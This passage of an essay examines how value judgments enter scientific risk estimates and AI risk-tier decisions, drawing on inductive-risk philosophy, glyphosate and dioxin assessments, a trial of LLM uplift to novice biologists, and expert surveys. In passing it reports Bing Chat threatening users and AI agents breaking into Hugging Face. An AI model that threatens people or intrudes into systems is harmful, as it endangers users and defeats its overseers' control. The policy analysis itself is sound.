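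The EPA's evidence has also come under more scrutiny. Gorge News Center's *MAHA Pushes Glyphosate Ban as EPA Nears New Safety Review* (2026) reports that a 25-year-old paper finding glyphosate safe was retracted in December 2025 because Monsanto had ghostwritten it. The retraction weakens the case for accepting a company's interpretation of its own data without checking it, though it doesn't change the tumour counts in the rodent studies.

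In September 2026 the EPA agreed to work with the Department of Health and Human Services on glyphosate research. National Law Review's *EPA and HHS Announce New Scientific Partnership to Strengthen Glyphosate Review* (2026) says that the EPA keeps sole authority over the decision and can choose how much weight to give the department's evidence. The EPA's updated risk assessment, due by the end of the year, will cover commercial products as well as the pure substance, which removes one of the differences between its assessment and IARC's.

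Two months later, scientists at the National Institutes of Health, which belongs to the same department, released three analyses linking glyphosate to cancer. The analyses have not yet passed peer review. Center for Biological Diversity's *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026) says they contrast sharply with the EPA's position, and SEJ's *Federal Scientists Flag New Cancer Concerns With Common Herbicide* (2026) says they could increase pressure on the EPA to change its view.

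The EPA does not appear to have published its new assessment by the end of November. National Law Review's *EPA Releases Glyphosate Human Health Open Literature Search Document for Public Comment* (2026) describes a search for relevant peer-reviewed studies and says the agency is unlikely to change its conclusions much. If the EPA keeps to its timetable and its preference for peer-reviewed work, it may finish the assessment without giving the three federal analyses much weight, whatever their scientific merit.

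## Whether the separation holds when the risk is contested

The glyphosate assessors disagreed partly about how strong a result in mice had to be before it counted as evidence that glyphosate causes cancer. Such disagreement threatens any plan to separate the scientific estimate from the policy decision. If scientists must decide how much evidence is enough, and the right amount depends on how bad a mistake would be, they have made part of the policy decision before a minister sees their estimate. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists can avoid this.

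### The argument from inductive risk

The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore judge that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
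5. Scientists therefore make value judgements as part of their job.

One of his examples is a drug that may contain a poison. People would need very strong evidence to accept that the amount was too small to kill anyone. They would need much less to accept that a batch of belt buckles had no defects.

Rudner thought earlier arguments that scientists make value judgments as part of their work were too weak. Those arguments relied on the facts that scientists have personal biases and choose topics they care about. A critic can reply that choosing a topic comes before the science, and that a good scientist tries to keep bias out. This reply doesn't work against Rudner's own argument, because even an unbiased scientist needs some standard for when to stop doubting.

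Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, rejected the first premise. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), he imagines a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. Suppose tests leave a 1% chance that it does (a figure added here for illustration). A vet might give the vaccine to pet monkeys, while a doctor would refuse to give it to children. A scientist who simply declares the batch safe or unsafe will mislead one of them. Jeffrey's solution is for the scientist to report the probability and let the vet and the doctor each decide whether to use the vaccine.

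Jeffrey's scientist assesses the risk, and the doctor and the vet decide what to do about it. If Jeffrey is right, governments that accept different levels of risk can use the same estimate, and the separation between estimate and decision holds even when a mistake would be terrible.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 1% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 1%, and needs enough evidence for that too. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses. He admitted that this was one of the most serious difficulties for his view, and that his view also needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence makes a hypothesis probable. But he thought Rudner's view would still fail even if these difficulties were fatal to his own.

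Jeffrey has the stronger argument about private belief, since a person can be fairly confident of something without settling on an exact degree of confidence. Advice to a government is different because somebody has to write it down. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that Rudner's critics had a point but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. She relaxes his assumption about the form in which scientists report their results, and repairs his answer about probabilities by distinguishing private from public decisions. An adviser might privately think that a risk is somewhere between 5% and 25%, without favouring any figure in that range. If the official form has boxes for "low", "medium" and "high", the adviser has to tick one, and ticking the wrong one could lead to deaths or financial losses.

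### Hedged reports

Gregor Betz defends the separation by arguing that scientists can avoid value-laden choices if they state their uncertainty openly and word their findings carefully. If the evidence doesn't support a single figure, they give a range. If it doesn't support a range, they say only what they can't rule out. His main example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments.

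*The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a reply to Betz, argues that the IPCC still has to "translate" its claims. O'Reilly explains in *Uncertainty* that the IPCC uses a specialised vocabulary to tell readers how confident its authors are. On its likelihood scale, "unlikely" means a probability of up to 33%. A 13% chance would therefore be "unlikely", so the term doesn't help an official who has to act on any chance above 5%.

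The IPCC could also print the 13%, so this objection is not decisive. A deeper problem is that a scientist can always hedge more. A scientist could be almost certain that an AI model multiplies a novice's chance of success by between 0.1 and 10, but no regulator could use that range. A narrower range is more useful but more likely to be wrong. Choosing the range therefore means weighing usefulness against the risk of error, which is Rudner's point again. Still, an error in a stated range is much easier to see and correct than one concealed by the word "safe".

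### Choices made before there is a number

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that scientists also risk error earlier, when they choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results. Hedging the final report may come too late to address those risks.

Her best example is a set of microscope slides from a rat study that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. The rats had eaten dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years, and regulators relied heavily on the study's counts of liver tumours in the females. A pathologist re-examined the slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and seven pathologists did so at the paper industry's request in 1990. The three evaluations produced different counts. The seven pathologists used new standards meant to make classification clearer, but still disagreed so often that they settled cases by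 majority vote.

If a pathologist counts every doubtful growth as cancer, regulators are less likely to underestimate the danger, but industry is more likely to pay for needless controls. Counting none of them has the opposite effect. Researchers normally limit this problem by not telling pathologists which animals got the chemical. That could not fully work here because the two higher doses had visibly damaged the rats' livers. After the 1990 evaluation, the state of Maine relaxed its dioxin rules.

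Douglas argues that values can affect how much evidence scientists should demand, but can never count as evidence for or against a claim. *The Use of Science in Policy-Making*, a longer study of the dioxin research, concludes that risk assessment "cannot be claimed to be value-free" and that the regulatory process has to change to allow for this.

Jeffrey could reply that each pathologist should report a probability of cancer for every slide. That would work in principle and might be worth the trouble for an important study, but an experiment involves hundreds of small choices, and nobody can attach a probability to all of them. The minister who receives the final figure can't tell how the doubtful slides affected it unless the scientists also recalculate it with those slides classified the other way.

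### A trial with 153 novices

The randomised trial of laboratory skills mentioned earlier is a good test of these arguments because it is one of the few direct measurements of whether AI helps people do dangerous biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 77 participants could use the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally help block dangerous requests.

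The participants attempted five tasks with harmless materials. Three of the tasks (growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus) represented the core of the work needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. A survey of specialists and superforecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

The researchers found no significant difference on this main measure, but so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed one. They calculated that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It would therefore have missed an effect of that size about 64% of the time, while its significance test limited false alarms to 5%. A regulator who took "no significant difference" to mean "safe" would be accepting that balance of errors, perhaps unknowingly, which is the trade-off Douglas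 describes.

The result for growing cells depended on which participants were included. Among all participants, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it, and the difference was significant. Trials usually include everyone, and the researchers had chosen that as their main analysis before they knew who was in which group. But someone worried about determined attackers could reasonably care more about the participants who attended nearly every session.

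Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). AI may therefore have slightly reduced the novices' chance of success or more than doubled it. Participants with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they did not finish.

### The estimate against a cut-off

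Consider a hypothetical government rule that puts a model in a higher tier if it at least doubles novices' success on a typical task. We can approximate the chance that the true multiplier exceeds two by assuming that its logarithm follows a bell curve, a common assumption for ratios.

The logarithms of 0.74 and 2.62 are −0.301 and 0.963. Their midpoint is 0.331, and they are 3.92 standard deviations apart, so one standard deviation is about 0.323. The logarithm of 2 is 0.693, which is 1.12 standard deviations above the midpoint, and about 13% of a bell curve's area lies beyond that point. The same approximation gives an 85% chance that AI helped at all, close to the 85.5% from the researchers' full model.

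The table applies three standards of proof to this cut-off and to three others.

| Cut-off | Chance that the true figure is higher | In the tier if officials need 95% certainty | In the tier if "more likely than not" is enough | In the tier if any chance above 5% counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 68% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1.5 times | 41% | No | No | Yes |
| 2 times | 13% | No | No | Yes |
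| 3 times | 1% | No | No | No |

With a cut-off of 2, the model stays out of the tier whether the government demands proof or goes by the best estimate. It goes in under precautionary classification, which OpenAI has used for several of its models. By the reasoning used earlier for the salamander, an official should put the model in the tier if missing a dangerous model is more than about 6.7 times as bad as restricting a safe one (0.87 ÷ 0.13). Further trials could not establish how many times as bad it is.

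Jeffrey's division of labour works fairly well here, since all three kinds of official can use the same 13%. But the figure also depends on the choice of measure. For the three core tasks together, the researchers' model gives a multiplier of 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35, and the same approximation puts the chance of exceeding 2 at about 7%. An official who acts on any chance above 10% would put the AI model in the tier if given the 13% estimate and leave it out if given the 7% one. A scientist could defend either measure, because the core sequence is closer to what an attacker would have to do, while the typical task uses more of the evidence.

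A different kind of test gives a much higher figure. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. Accuracy more than tripled, and the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high (interval 2.63 to 6.87). A government would have classified the models as dangerous if it had based its tier on computer tasks, but might not have if it had used laboratory work.

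None of these figures measures the risk of an attack. The novices had a fully equipped laboratory and did the tasks separately, without having to obtain dangerous materials, assemble the results into a weapon or avoid the police. A model that doubled their success at growing cells would not necessarily double the number of epidemics. The figures could also understate the danger, because newer models are more capable and people are getting better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. To use that result in a tier based on expected harm, someone would have to estimate the likelihood of every other step from intention to epidemic, mostly from expert judgement.

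### When the experts themselves disagree

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 experts to make judgements of this kind. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and answer again. For each of 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts divided their probability among five grades of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030 if governments and companies took no additional measures. With pragmatic, cost-effective measures, the average chance stayed above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

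These headline figures are means, and a mean can hide deep disagreement. If 90 of 100 experts put a risk at 1% and the other ten put it at 91%, the mean is 10%, the same as if all 100 had said 10%. A government might want to act in both cases, but with the divided panel it would first want to know what evidence led the ten to their estimate.

The definition of "catastrophic" also contains a value judgement. It covers more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or civilisation-scale harms with no dollar figure, such as the collapse of democratic norms. If the first two cut-offs are equally bad, one death is as bad as $100,000 in damage. The same calculation for Anthropic's draft bill gave $20 million per casualty. The survey's designers were probably not trying to put a price on life, but a 10% chance of losing $100 billion worldwide is a very different warning from a 10%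 chance of losing a million people.

MIT then moves from the estimate to a decision in a single sentence, claiming that a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years would be "intolerable" under most established frameworks. That is surely right for a million deaths, but less obvious for $100 billion in damage from a technology that might earn far more. The experts' probabilities can't show where the limit should be. Many of the study's authors were also on the panel, and people who join a study of AI risk may be more worried about it than other experts are, though that doesn't make their estimates wrong.

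Discussion doesn't always bring experts closer to agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute published a project in 2024 in which 22 forecasters and AI specialists who disagreed about AI risk spent weeks examining each other's reasons. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other. The participants looked for questions whose answers would soon be known and might change their minds, but they expected one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

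If the cut-off were 5%, the two groups would put AI on opposite sides of it. An official who wanted one number could take the ordinary average of 20% and 0.12%, which is about 10%. A geometric average, which some forecasters prefer for small probabilities, is about 1.5%. The choice of average would therefore decide whether AI is above the cut-off. Statisticians can explain what each method assumes about the experts, but they can't test which works better, because there are no past existential catastrophes to compare with.

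Jeffrey knew that many statisticians of his day thought some hypotheses had no justifiable probability. For such cases, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed the minimax rule, which chooses the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Applied to AI, the rule could put every model in the top risk tier for as long as anyone could describe a plausible disaster. Jeffrey thought the rule too pessimistic for general use but sometimes wise, and complained that nobody had explained when to use it. People who argue about precaution in AI policy still haven't agreed on when to use it.

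### Demands for evidence before regulation

Because the risk is uncertain, some politicians and researchers want more evidence before governments act. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote several of them in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence are meaningless because there is no past data to calibrate them. A group of 17 researchers wants a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policies.

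Casper and colleagues reply that a government that waits for evidence will get biased evidence, partly because companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and an unprecedented disaster leaves no evidence until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before it exploded, and engineers neglected safety warnings partly because of that record.

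Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a required nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them and the United States one.

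The reasoning in Jeffrey's vaccine example also applies to law. The same 13% chance might justify requiring a developer to register a model and report incidents, but not banning the model. A tier scheme could therefore set a different standard of proof for each obligation, without requiring a single finding, for every purpose, on whether the model is dangerous.

The two sides may also disagree less than they seem to. The 17 researchers ask for strong evidence only for policies that commit a government heavily, and Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify delaying such policies. Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the 17 had industry ties that the article did not disclose. Readers should know about those ties, but they don't refute the argument for strong evidence before a ban.

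The weakest part of the case for process rules is the claim that they impose very little burden. That is plausible for registration but less so for independent assessments, and a process rule can turn into a substantive one. For example, the review in the American AI Security Act looks like a process rule, but it could end in recommendations that the developer must carry out. Casper and colleagues respond to this concern by saying that any later restriction would come from people persuaded by the evidence. That is reassuring if those people need new evidence to go further, but much less so if the first law already lets them restrict a model.

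Sceptics are right that "nobody can rule it out" applies to almost any new model. But requiring proof of mass casualties before any regulation is too strict, because that proof would come only after many people had died. The evidence on cyberattacks has also changed since Newsom's veto. AI agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, which killed nobody but gave companies and regulators a real incident to study.

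### Publishing the estimate and fixing the rule

The simplest remedy is to publish more of the estimate. For the invented cut-off, an assessor could publish the whole curve, so that each government could read off the chance of exceeding its own limit. The assessor would also give the results for the core tasks, for all participants and for those who stayed to the end. If every reasonable version of the estimate puts the model on the same side of the line, the assessor's choices among them don't affect that decision. If the versions put it on different sides, the minister at least learns which choice makes the difference.

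An assessor should publish dissent in a similar way. A split of 20% against 0.12% is more informative than either average, especially if each group explains what would change its mind. A vote like the pathologists' is sometimes unavoidable, but the assessor should then publish the count. If an assessor publishes several figures, a company or campaign group can quote whichever one suits it. A single official number is harder to misuse, which is a reason to publish a main estimate alongside the others.

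Governments can also fix the decision rule before the results arrive. The biology trial shows why this helps and why it is difficult. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, so nobody can accuse them of picking a convenient one afterwards. But they still had to change the planned statistical test because so few people succeeded. They also lowered the threshold for success in producing a virus after the study ended, though before they knew which participants had used AI. The most useful estimate, the multiplier of 1.42, came from an analysis they had not planned.

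A rule based only on the registered measure would have excluded that estimate, but one that allowed any later analysis would have settled very little in advance. A workable rule would specify the measure, the cut-off, the standard of proof and what happens if the study is too small, such as keeping the model in the higher tier for six months while researchers run a larger trial. Without such a provision, an inconclusive study favors whichever side doesn't bear the burden of proof.

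### Questioning experts and involving the public

Where no trial is possible, assessors have to ask experts. A structured procedure makes experts define the event, give a range and explain their reasons before they hear from their colleagues, so it is harder for the most senior or talkative person to dominate. But the procedure can't supply knowledge that nobody has. In the biology trial, forecasters predicted 27% success with AI, which was too high by a factor of five. A government that had set its tiers by their forecast would have overestimated how much AI helped.

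Organisers can ask experts to predict the results of trials that are due to report soon, then give more weight to those whose predictions were accurate. For AI, this would test forecasts of laboratory skills and cyberattacks fairly quickly. An expert's record on these trials would be a poor guide to how well they forecast rare disasters, because someone who predicts student experiments well may have no special insight into terrorism.

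The National Research Council, which had published the Red Book, returned to the problem in 1996 with *Understanding Risk*, edited by Paul Stern and Harvey Fineberg. The report recommended that analysts and the people affected by a decision talk to each other repeatedly, starting when they decide what to study. The affected people might care about a harm the analysts had left out, and the analysts' results might raise new questions for both groups.

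In philosophy of science, the abstract of a talk at the July 2026 conference of the AAP (2026), a philosophy association, makes a similar point. It argues that scientists do much more than report how probable a hypothesis is, because they also help decide which policies, possible events and outcomes are worth considering. If so, Jeffrey's scientist has influenced the decision before calculating any probability, by choosing to ask whether the vaccine is safe and not, say, whether a different vaccine would be better.

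Involving other people early in the biology trial might have changed what it measured. Hospital managers might care most about whether AI helps someone with two years of training, who is more likely to succeed than a novice. Security officials might ask about the most successful tenth of participants instead of the average. These choices depend on values, even when no one tampers with the results.

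Such exchanges take time, and well-funded groups can afford to attend more meetings. Canada's consultations on threatened species show how officials can use a duty to consult as a reason to delay. An exchange about AI risk tiers would need a deadline. It would probably work better for choosing measures and cut-offs once a year than for classifying each new model.

### Panels that only estimate

Governments have already set up international panels that assess AI without recommending policy. One of them produces the *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which reviews the evidence on capabilities, risks and safeguards. In 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a separate 40-member scientific panel on AI, whose reports are also meant to inform policy without prescribing it.

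The IPCC works on the same principle, that its reports should be relevant to policy but neutral about it. Its history suggests that neutrality is hard to maintain. Experts write the reports, but governments approve the summaries for policymakers line by line. This makes it difficult for governments to disown the findings later, but it also gives those who decide policy a say in how the findings are worded.

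According to INGSA (2023), a network for scientific advice to governments, several parts of the US government wanted official oversight of climate assessments because the results would matter so much. Some developing countries feared that the West's dominance of climate science would let it dictate the terms of any response. The same worry applies to AI, since most of the leading models come from the United States and China. Choosing panel members from many countries helps, but those members still depend on a few companies for access to the models.

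An international panel would also be too slow to place individual models in tiers. OpenAI took 25 days to settle Astra's cyber rating, while a large review of research takes months. A panel could be more useful if it settled questions that arise for every model, such as how to convert a result from a laboratory trial into a range for the risk of an attack, or how to combine the judgments of experts who disagree. National assessors could then follow a published method instead of having to choose one while a company waited to release its model.
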